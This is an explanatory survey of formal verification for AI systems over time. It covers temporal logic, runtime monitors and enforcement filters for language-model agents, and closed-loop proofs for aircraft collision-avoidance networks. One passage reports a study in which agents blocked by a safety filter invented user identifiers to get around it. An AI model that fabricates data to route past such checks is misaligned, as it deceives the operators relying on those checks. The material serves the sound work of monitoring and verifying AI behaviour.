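# Verifying the behaviour of AI programs over time: from neural controllers to language-model agents

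## Properties over time and why they are harder to verify

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement. For neural networks, the requirement usually concerns a single output. An engineer chooses a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel, and asks whether the network's output is acceptable for every input in the region. In symbols, the question is whether N(x) lies in Y for every x in X, where N is the network, X is the region and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The region contains too many inputs to test one at a time, so a verification program works from the network's weights. This problem can be hard, but it does not involve behaviour over time.

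By contrast, a network that steers an aircraft affects its own later inputs, because each command moves the aircraft and the next input depends on where the aircraft has gone. The same holds for a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model selects software tools to call and receives the result of each call before it selects the next. Most of the requirements that matter for such systems apply to a whole run. For example, checking that two aircraft never come too close, or that no payment goes out before someone has approved it, requires looking at more than one output.

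The difference is visible even when the final output is correct. *AgentLTL* (2026), which describes a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, illustrates it with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs have the same prompt and the same correct final answer. In the first run, the agent retrieved material before answering and satisfied all three procedural rules in the example, whereas in the second it made no retrieval calls and violated all three.

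### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is the ordered record of one run. For a controlled system, it lists the states, such as position and speed, at each time step. For an agent, it lists the messages, tool calls and results. A temporal property is a condition on a whole trace. Some security properties cannot be checked on a single trace. For example, checking that a secret input does not affect public outputs requires comparing several runs.

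The standard formal language for temporal properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its formulas combine basic statements that are true or false at each position of the trace ("a payment happens here"), using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and operators that refer to later positions.

| Operator | Written | Holds at a position when |
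|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at the following position |
| always | G p | p holds at this position and at every later one |
| eventually | F p | p holds at this position or at some later one |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that |

Next and until are enough to define the other two operators. "Eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never holds. The operators can also be nested. For example, G(open → F close) requires every opening of a file to be followed at some point by a closing.

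Plain LTL cannot count or compare data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, gives the example of a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window, which needs either a special encoding or a richer language such as metric first-order temporal logic. The file rule above has a milder form of the same problem, because it needs a separate copy of the formula for each file to ensure that the file closed is the one that was opened.

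A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps of a run, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can refute it, because the good thing may still come. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every temporal property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a different, machine-checked proof of the theorem. The two kinds of property call for different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one must show that progress cannot stall forever, usually by finding a quantity that decreases but cannot do so forever.

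Properties can also be bounded, covering a fixed number of steps, or unbounded, covering all future steps. "No collision within the next 20 steps" is bounded, so 20 steps of a run are enough to tell whether the run satisfies it. "No collision ever" is unbounded, so a finite run can refute it but never confirm it. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Every opened file is eventually closed" is a liveness property, but "every opened file is closed within ten calls" is a safety property, because a finite run violates it once ten calls have passed with the file still open.

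### Three verdicts, and the end of a run

A monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step and reports whether a temporal property is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The third verdict is necessary because LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, and a monitor has read only the beginning of one. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of what the monitor has read so far satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, that a "true" or "false" verdict is permanent, because it already accounts for every possible continuation.

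A monitor cannot determine the verdict on a compound property just by combining the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, "eventually p" and "eventually not p" are both undecided, but their disjunction is already true because p must either hold or fail at the first position. Amjad and colleagues show that a monitor can instead rewrite the formula after each step into the obligation that remains. The verdict is "true" when that obligation has become trivial and "false" when it has become impossible to meet.

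Some properties can never be confirmed or refuted from a finite record. Amjad and colleagues give the example of the rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. Any finite record could continue with every request being acknowledged or with some request waiting forever, so the monitor reports "?" at every step of every run. Bollig calls a property monitorable if every finite beginning has some finite continuation that produces a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, and so is "eventually p", which a single occurrence of p confirms, but "infinitely often p" is not.

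Agent runs, however, end, so it makes sense to ask whether a property holds of the finite trace. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) is the standard account of a variant of LTL for this purpose. In this variant, "always" means at every position up to the last, "eventually" means no later than the last position, and every property is either true or false of the trace. Some formulas change their meaning. On an infinite trace, "always eventually p" requires p to recur forever. On a finite trace, it is equivalent to p holding at the last position, and De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "eventually always p" is equivalent to the same condition. The request rule is still useful because it requires every request in the trace to be acknowledged before the end.

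The last position of a finite trace has no successor, so the operator "next" needs a definition there. *LeanLTL* (2025), which describes a library of temporal logics for the proof assistant Lean, gives two options. Strong next is false at the last position, and weak next is true there.

### A four-call trace checked by hand

A hypothetical agent that pays invoices makes four calls in one run: it opens the file invoice.pdf, obtains a manager's approval, reads a secret banking key, and pays. Three rules apply to this run.

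Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express requirements on the order and timing of an agent's actions. The requirement that an approval precede any payment is (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay, which means that either no payment happens until an approval does, or no payment happens at all. The requirement that every opened file is eventually closed is G(open → F close). The requirement that no export happens within two steps of reading a secret is G(secret → (X ¬export ∧ X X ¬export)).

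| Moment | Approval before payment | Opened file gets closed | No export within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| after call 1, open | ? | ? | ? |
| after call 2, approval | true | ? | ? |
| after call 3, read secret | true | ? | ? |
| after call 4, pay | true | ? | ? |
| run over | true | false | true |

The approval rule is satisfied at the second call, because an approval has occurred before any payment and nothing later in the run can change that. This also means that one approval covers every later payment in the run, which is a weakness in the rule. If the company wants a fresh approval for each payment, it needs a different formula, whose verdict would still be open after call 4.

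The file rule stays undecided throughout. After the first call, the monitor records the obligation "eventually close invoice.pdf", and the next three calls neither fulfil it nor make it impossible to fulfil. It becomes a violation only when the run ends. If the agent had closed the file at a fifth call, the verdict would still have been "?", since the agent might have opened another file afterwards. An operator who wants an earlier warning needs to add a deadline. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) does this for required responses in radio procedures, treating an obligation as inconclusive until its time limit has passed and as false from then on if no response has come.

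The export rule is a safety property, so if the fourth call had sent the key to an outside address, the verdict would have become "false" at that call and stayed so. In the actual run the fourth call is harmless, but the run stops while the ban still covers one more call. With weak next, the rule holds despite the missing fifth call. With strong next, which De Giacomo and Vardi's definition uses, "at the next position there is no export" is false where there is no next position, so the formula as written is violated even though the agent never exported anything. Rewriting the inner part as ¬(X export ∨ X X export) fixes this. The two versions are equivalent on infinite traces but differ on this one, so anyone who writes rules for agents must know which semantics the checking program uses.

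### Sources of difficulty

The discussion so far concerned a single trace, but verification in the strong sense must cover every trace that a system can produce. A learned component makes this hard in several ways.

An open-loop analysis covers the network alone, as in the static question, while a closed-loop analysis also covers the environment the network acts on. If xₜ is the state at step t, N(xₜ) is the network's command in that state, and f describes how the environment responds to a command, the closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(xₜ)). A typical question is whether any allowed starting state can lead to a bad state within T steps.

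To write out the state at step T, one has to substitute the equation into itself T times, which nests the network inside itself. Many networks are built from ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 300 of them has at most 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, and within each pattern the network is a linear function. Over 20 steps there are 6,000 units and up to 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Most patterns never occur, and verification programs succeed by ruling them out in bulk, but each further step adds another copy of the network to the problem.

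Memory makes these properties even harder to verify. A network with internal memory can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, so a result such as "on this input the output is acceptable" must also specify which memory contents it covers. The verifier must therefore track the memory as part of the state. In a language-model agent, the memory is the text of the run so far, including web pages and files that other people wrote. An agent that obeys a rule when this history is short and clean may break it when the history is long, and the set of possible histories grows with every call.

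The network's outputs change its later inputs, so any claim about a run needs some description of how the surroundings respond, which is the function f. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems. One of its case studies is a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables by sonar, without GPS, in currents that engineers can describe only in part. In another, on a robotic arm for grasping space debris, researchers worked with 20 formal requirements and found that some which looked satisfactory in simulation ran up against the limits of the physical hardware. A closed-loop proof depends on f as much as on the network N, so if f is wrong, the vehicle may still hit the pipe even though the theorem is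 true. Nobody has such a function for an agent that browses the web or writes to people.

The reachable set is all the states the system can be in at a given time, from any allowed start. Even with a good model, it usually cannot be calculated exactly, so verification programs mostly compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the over-approximation contains no bad states, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain a bad state, the alarm may be false, because the system may never reach that state. Such a method is sound, because it never declares a false property proved, but not complete, because it leaves some of the cases it accepts unsettled.

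In a loop, the excess from one step feeds into the next and can grow. Suppose a controller issues the command u = x/2 and the state moves to x − u. From starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves at every step. A crude calculation that ignores the link between x and u lets x range over [−1, 1] and u over [−½, ½] separately, which gives [−1½, 1½] after one step. After ten steps, the true range extends less than 0.001 either side of zero, while the calculated range extends about 58. Better methods keep track of the link but take more computing time.

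If the number of steps T is fixed, one can in principle unroll the loop and check it. An unbounded property has no last step, and success up to step 1,000 does not guarantee success at step 1,001. Proofs of unbounded safety therefore tend to rest on an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the set also contains no bad state, the property holds forever. Finding such a set is the hard part. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle it for every neural controller.

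For language-model agents, exhaustive checking fails much earlier. An agent with ten possible calls at each step has 10³⁰ possible sequences of 30 calls, even ignoring the calls' arguments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software-engineering tasks can take more than 100. One tool in the review can check workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second because developers fix the graph in advance, but most agents generate their plan as they go.

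Finally, agents are stochastic. The same prompt can lead to different runs, because the program draws each piece of text at random from the language model's probabilities. One approach is to assume that the language model can do anything at each step and require the property to hold in every case. Bollig notes that a formal model built this way may include executions that are impossible in reality, so a failed check can be misleading. A language model also gives almost every text some tiny probability, so nearly any rule about its own choices will fail. The alternative is to require a probability, for instance that the agent obeys the rule in at least 99% of runs. This is a weaker claim, and testing it takes many runs. Three hundred independent runs without a violation are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 1%.

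### Why per-step reliability is not enough

Measuring how often a single step goes wrong does not avoid these difficulties, because even rare errors become likely over a long run. If each step is correct with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps is free of errors with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps, the probability falls to about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require cutting the error rate per step from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

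The 37% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. If one run in a thousand goes wrong at every step and all other runs are perfect, each step is correct with probability 0.999 and 99.9% of runs are error-free. If instead every run contains exactly one error, at a random one of its 1,000 steps, each step is still correct with probability 0.999, but no run is error-free. The average reliability of a step is therefore compatible with almost any reliability of the run, and narrowing the range requires knowing how errors cluster.

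Errors can be expected to cluster in a closed loop, because each one changes the later inputs. After a small error, the system is in a situation that was rare in its training and testing, where its error rate may be higher than the measured one. A known bound from imitation learning, the training of a system on examples of expert behaviour, shows how errors can compound. With a per-step error ε over T steps, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε, compared with Tε if errors did not compound. Leaving constants aside, for ε = 0.001 and 100 steps that is 10 mistakes compared with 0.1. Dantas and colleagues hypothesise that something similar happens when a safety filter refuses an agent's action and leaves the agent with an unfamiliar history, but none of the studies in their review tests this. An agent can also recover from an error, for example by reading an error message and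 correcting its call, and the mistake may then have no effect on whether any rule is satisfied.

A more basic objection to counting errors per step is that many temporal properties do not break down into steps that are right or wrong. In the invoice example, reading the banking key was legitimate, and sending a file to an outside address might be legitimate in other circumstances. The violation was sending the file shortly after reading the key, which a measure of per-step accuracy cannot capture.

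### Four kinds of result

What we can establish about a system's runs depends on how much of the system we can inspect. The literature contains four kinds of result, which are easy to confuse because all of them are called verification.

When the weights and a model of the environment are available, they can be used to prove that a property holds on every run the environment model allows, from every allowed start, including runs nobody has observed. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the environment model, and the method works only for networks of limited size. *SoK* describes static verification of whole systems that contain a large language model as currently impractical.

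A second approach is to observe the system, fit a small model to its behaviour, and prove the property of that model. The model might be a finite automaton or a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. The proof can be complete and exact, but whether its conclusion holds for the original system depends on the fit, and the model will lack any rare behaviour that never occurred in the observed runs. Dantas and colleagues describe a monitor that works this way, ProbGuard, with an accuracy bound that relates the chance of a wrong warning to the number of observed traces. Such bounds assume that future runs resemble past ones, which may not be true under a new task or attack.

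Checking a recorded trace requires neither weights nor a model, so it suits black-box systems. If the checking program is correct, the result is certain, but only for that one run. The check is also limited to what the record contains, so it cannot confirm that an approval came before a payment if the log leaves approvals out. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports this problem in public collections of recorded agent attacks, which largely lack approvals and timestamps.

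Enforcement, the last of the four, prevents or changes an action during the run because it would violate a property. It can give a guarantee over all runs without any analysis of the language model, because the guarantee comes from the program between the model and its tools. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, prove that every execution that reaches the safe end state complies with the specification. The theorem does not cover executions that finish in the error state, so it does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task. Blocking alone also cannot ensure a liveness property. For example, a filter can stop an export, but refusing calls cannot make the agent close a file. A filter that checks each action without considering later ones may also allow an action that leaves the agent with no permitted way to reach its goal.

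How much this hinders agents in practice is uncertain. In a study by Dantas and colleagues of agents handling customer transactions, the filter stopped up to 94% of the forbidden actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked the regular path, the agents invented user identifiers, and many runs got stuck in a loop of refusals. The study used two fairly small open-weight models on a single benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures, so they may not apply to stronger agents.

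## Aircraft collision avoidance: single advisories and whole encounters

The neural controllers that verification researchers have studied most are small networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another. They come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Researchers first checked these networks one advisory at a time and later over whole encounters, and the two kinds of check gave very different impressions of the same system.

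### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu recommends turns to the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities describe the encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the intruder's bearing and heading relative to the ownship, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

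The designers computed the advice in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and calculated a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of the seven quantities. The resulting table holds 600 million scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table takes over 2 GB even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, while older certified aircraft hardware needs one below about 120 MB.

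They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. In many situations the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap their order. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A measure that gave a heavier penalty to errors that changed the order raised this to 90–94%. The network needed about a thousandth of the table's storage and did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in simulation.

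Researchers verify a version that uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes the other five quantities as input and returns five scores, and the lowest determines the advisory.

### Ten properties of a single advisory

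In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a program for verifying ReLU networks and tested it on ten properties of this system. All ten are open-loop. Each gives a range for every input and a condition that the scores must meet. One property is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

Two properties about an intruder straight ahead held on all 42 networks that the researchers tested, and four properties of single networks also held. A property about a distant, slow intruder held on 41 networks. The program ran out of time on the other four networks and on one single-network property.

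Two properties failed. One, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The other failure was a genuine departure from the lookup table, and they planned to correct it by retraining.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes these properties, as 186 separate problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, proving the distant-intruder property on 41 networks took more than four days of computing in total.

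Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that aircraft stay apart. For example, property φ₃ requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 ft ahead and flying almost directly towards the ownship, with the ownship's speed at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's at least 960 ft/s. The property holds, but the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 ft/s, so they come within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 20 ft. If the two are at the same altitude, every encounter that φ₃ covers therefore ends in a near mid-air collision, which means a separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. A useful advisory would have to come much earlier, and φ₃ does not cover earlier advisories.

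φ₃ also does not restrict the direction of the turn, so a network could satisfy it by alternating between left and right every second. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call properties of this kind "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove closed-loop safety for the system's full operating range. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range, and is unsafe if they ever come within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s.

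Their method, state quantization, rounds the state before it reaches the network. In the first attempt they used steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. All states in the same grid cell then receive the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once per cell. The method doesn't need to analyse the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size or design.

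The search starts from the collisions and runs backwards in time. Bak and Tran divide the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces by the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft are flying level with each other or converging vertically. For each piece, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that last advisory. It then runs the networks on every grid cell in this earlier set and keeps only the cells where they would have issued that advisory. The program repeats these steps on the remaining cells. If no cells remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search reaches a state beyond 60,760 ft, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

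Searching backward from the collisions keeps the search small, because most branches end early. The backward step is also exact, because the aircraft's motion during one second at a constant turn rate is an invertible linear map. The search therefore avoids the error that accumulates in an over-approximation.

Bak and Tran prove that if the search finds no path, the rounded system is safe. If it finds one, they replay it from the same starting point on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay is safe, they halve the grid spacings in turn and search again. They prove that this procedure ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system. The safety proof does not carry over to the original networks.

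The first search found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred in the original system. In one, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range and keep the ownship turning right for the rest of the encounter, which ends with the aircraft 309 ft apart.

In a more troubling case, a fast intruder approaches from behind a slow ownship that is already clear of its path. Based on their initial positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart if both had flown straight. But the networks advise the ownship to turn right, back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 ft. Developers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that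 measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried restricting its speed. With speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. In the original system, they found a collision at 964 ft/s, just below that range. Collisions can also occur when the intruder is slow. In a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the value of its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input causes the collision.

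Random testing would have found some of these problems. Bak and Tran ran simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters in an earlier evaluation of the prototype. A batch contained an average of 17 unsafe encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million runs, when they were converging vertically. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no unsafe encounter had an intruder slower than 927 ft/s.

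Forward analysis of the same networks had left the question open. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) over-approximated the set of reachable states for two aircraft at the same altitude, starting 8,000 ft apart and flying at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest remained undecided because the possible collisions flagged there could be false alarms. Their proof covers every instant, whereas Bak and Tran check the distance between the aircraft only once a second.

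### What favourable assumptions do to each result

Bak and Tran's model of an encounter assumes favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real aircraft have noisy sensors, take time to bank into a turn, and meet intruders that manoeuvre.

A single bad run is enough to show that a system is unsafe. Favourable assumptions reduce the number of runs that could contain a failure, so finding one anyway is a stronger result. Earlier simulations had also produced near-collisions, but their models included noise and imprecise manoeuvres, so nobody could tell whether the networks were to blame. In Bak and Tran's runs, only the networks could have caused the failures.

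By contrast, favourable assumptions weaken a proof of safety because the proof then covers fewer runs. The proof for a fast ownship does not apply to an encounter in which the intruder turns or the ownship responds two seconds late. Checking the distance once a second could also make a proof miss a collision between two checks, though the collisions that Bak and Tran report are real in their model.

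No real aircraft behaves exactly as the ideal model does, so the argument from favourable assumptions works best for collisions that would still happen after a small disturbance. The encounter at 964 ft/s ends with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the limit, so a slight change might turn it into a permitted miss. The margin is much larger when the ownship turns back into the intruder's path.

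### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

Julian and Kochenderfer also built VerticalCAS, an open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa, the variant for large crewed aircraft. VerticalCAS recommends climbs and descents to a pilot, so the outcome of an encounter depends on how soon and how strongly the pilot responds.

For intruders in level flight, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that VerticalCAS avoids near-collisions for all future time if the pilot's acceleration stays close to a nominal value for each advisory. The proof still worked when they widened the permitted accelerations by 5 ft/s² in each direction, although the guaranteed separation when horizontal separation runs out fell from 390 to 101 ft. The proof failed at 6 ft/s², possibly because of over-approximation.

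Delayed pilot responses were more damaging: in the analysis, a delay of up to three seconds led to near-collisions even with nominal accelerations. The networks could advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory to climb, then reverse their advice once the pilot's aircraft had passed above the intruder. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored safety.

A version of VerticalCAS is now a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for closed-loop verification programs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes nine networks, each with five layers of 20 ReLU units. At each one-second step, the previous advisory determines which network chooses the next one. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, the previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25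 seconds. The ownship is descending towards the intruder's altitude at one of four initial rates. The property requires a vertical separation of more than 100 ft after each of the next ten steps.

For most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations, and the full specification requires the property to hold for every choice. Because some programs cannot handle this efficiently, the competition also allows two simplified versions. One always uses the middle acceleration, and the other always uses the acceleration that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA, a verification program that computes reachable sets, gave these results:

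| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

A simple calculation gives the same results as CORA and helps explain the pattern. Suppose the networks respond at once with an ordinary instruction to climb. If the ownship starts d ft above the intruder, descends at r ft/s and accelerates upwards at a ft/s², its separation after k seconds is d − rk + ak²/2. With the middle acceleration of about 9.4 ft/s², the separation never falls below 102 ft when r = 22.5, but it can fall to about 97 ft after two seconds when r = 25.5. With the worst-case acceleration of about 8 ft/s², r = 22.5 also leads to a violation, after three seconds.

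The formula also shows that the networks don't cause every violation. With r = 28.5, even the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, about 10.7 ft/s², leaves less than 98 ft after two seconds, so no controller could satisfy the property. A violation doesn't imply a near-collision, because all ten checks take place while the aircraft are at least 15 seconds away from losing horizontal separation.

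Fixing one acceleration per step checks much less than the full specification. With three choices at each of ten steps, a single starting state can have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of pilot responses, and the simplified versions follow only one. A violation on that sequence refutes the full specification, so CORA's results show that it fails for −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5. The −19.5 case remains open because the worst-case version picks the acceleration that is worst at each moment. A gentler choice could lead to a state in which the networks issue worse advice, which might eventually make the separation smaller.

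### Proving the physics once and checking the network separately

All the closed-loop methods described so far follow the aircraft and the networks together, step by step. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) analyses them separately. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion, shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The remaining step is to check that the network always chooses a permitted action.

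*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains the idea with a car on a line. The controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds, and the car's position p must never become negative. A suitable envelope permits any v with p + vT ≥ 0. If p is non-negative and the controller chooses a permitted v, p stays non-negative until the next decision, when the same argument applies. So p ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant, and the car's position never becomes negative.

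For a network N that chooses the velocity, we still have to check that N(p) ≥ −p/T for every p ≥ 0. Like the open-loop properties of ACAS Xu, this condition concerns one input and its output. Unlike those properties, which come from an engineer's intuition about sensible behaviour, it comes from a proof about the car's motion, so satisfying it guarantees safety over time. In general, the network's action must lie within the envelope in every state of the invariant.

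The static check of the network involves only one decision, so the time limit disappears and errors no longer grow from step to step. The proof about the physics can also serve for any number of networks, so a developer who retrains a network only has to run the static check again.

This approach requires someone to find an envelope and an invariant and prove them correct, which is difficult for complicated physics. Teuber and colleagues take theirs from existing work on control and aircraft safety. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a way to obtain envelopes by using reachable sets over a limited time to establish an invariant that guarantees safety for all time. The model of the physics must still be accurate, as in any closed-loop proof.

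The static check is also harder than an ordinary open-loop check, because envelopes for moving vehicles usually involve squares and products of speeds, distances and times, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a program that splits the condition into linear pieces, passes them to an existing verifier, and tests any counterexample against the exact condition. For the aircraft case, their program produced about 19,000 queries, while a straightforward method of splitting could have produced up to 39 trillion. The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU units.

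They applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. The analysis covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, with 6 to 40 seconds until loss of horizontal separation. The networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each check took under half an hour. The six networks that run after an instruction to climb or descend all failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, and the network then advised a descent at that rate, which led to an avoidable near-collision six seconds later.

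The two successes do not show that the whole system is safe. The advisory determines which network runs next, so an encounter can start with a network that passed and switch to one that failed. Like earlier work on the envelope, Teuber and colleagues also left "clear of conflict" out of the analysis, so a network that wrongly reported no danger could still pass. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

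Networks can fail the envelope check and still be safe in every encounter covered by a proof like Julian and Kochenderfer's. The check covers every state in the invariant, including states that the networks' earlier advice might have prevented. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof starts when the system first issues alerts and follows only the states that can arise from there, assuming the pilot responds within narrow limits. Designers who want to use the envelope method on a system like this may have to train the networks to respect the envelope from the start.

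## Neural controllers in the annual closed-loop verification competition

VerticalCAS is one of 12 benchmarks in the ARCH-COMP category for neural network control systems, which has run every year since 2019. Four programs took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. All ran on the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues present the results as a survey of what current programs can do and do not rank the programs. The organisers have kept the same benchmarks since 2024, partly because some remain unsolved.

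Each benchmark combines a trained network with equations for a physical system, a set of starting states and a property with a time limit. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controlled car must keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. Other benchmarks set a target, such as the unicycle benchmark, in which a simplified car must reach a given position, heading and speed within 10 seconds.

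The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The controller for the airplane model has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Programs that analyse a network in isolation can handle larger ones, but closed-loop verification has to cover repeated decisions. The quadrotor's controller makes 50 decisions in 5 seconds, and the controller that balances a pole on a cart makes 500 in 10 seconds.

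### Forward reachability, one decision at a time

The programs in the competition mostly work forwards from the starting states, whereas Bak and Tran searched backwards from aircraft collisions. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic cycle. A program starts with a set containing every possible current state, computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that new set.

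The program first encloses the starting states in a shape that is easy to calculate with, such as a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. It then bounds the controller's output for all states in the box. For example, if the input x to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, the unit's output lies between the lines 0 and ¾(x + 1). The program can find two such lines for every unit and combine them layer by layer into a lower and an upper limit on each command.

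Next, the program computes how the physical state changes. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals, every 0.1 seconds for the quadrotor, and holds its command until the next reading. The state keeps changing between readings, so the program must also enclose all the states the system could pass through in that time. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do this with Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in its starting values plus an error interval that covers what the polynomial leaves out. The set that encloses the possible states at the next reading becomes the starting set for the next command.

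If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the whole period. To prove that the system reaches a target, the program must show that a computed set lies entirely inside the target. An overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm, so CORA looks for real violations by simulating random runs. If it finds one, it repeats that run with reachability analysis, because a simulation has numerical errors and so does not prove the violation.

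### The wrapping effect

A box discards the relations between state variables, much as the crude calculation for the controller u = x/2 ignored the link between state and command. Suppose a vehicle starts at position 0 with an unknown constant speed between 9 and 11 m/s. After one second, a box around its possible states also includes a position of 11 m with a speed of 9 m/s, which is impossible because a vehicle at that speed would have travelled only 9 m. Every later step of the calculation must then account for this impossible state.

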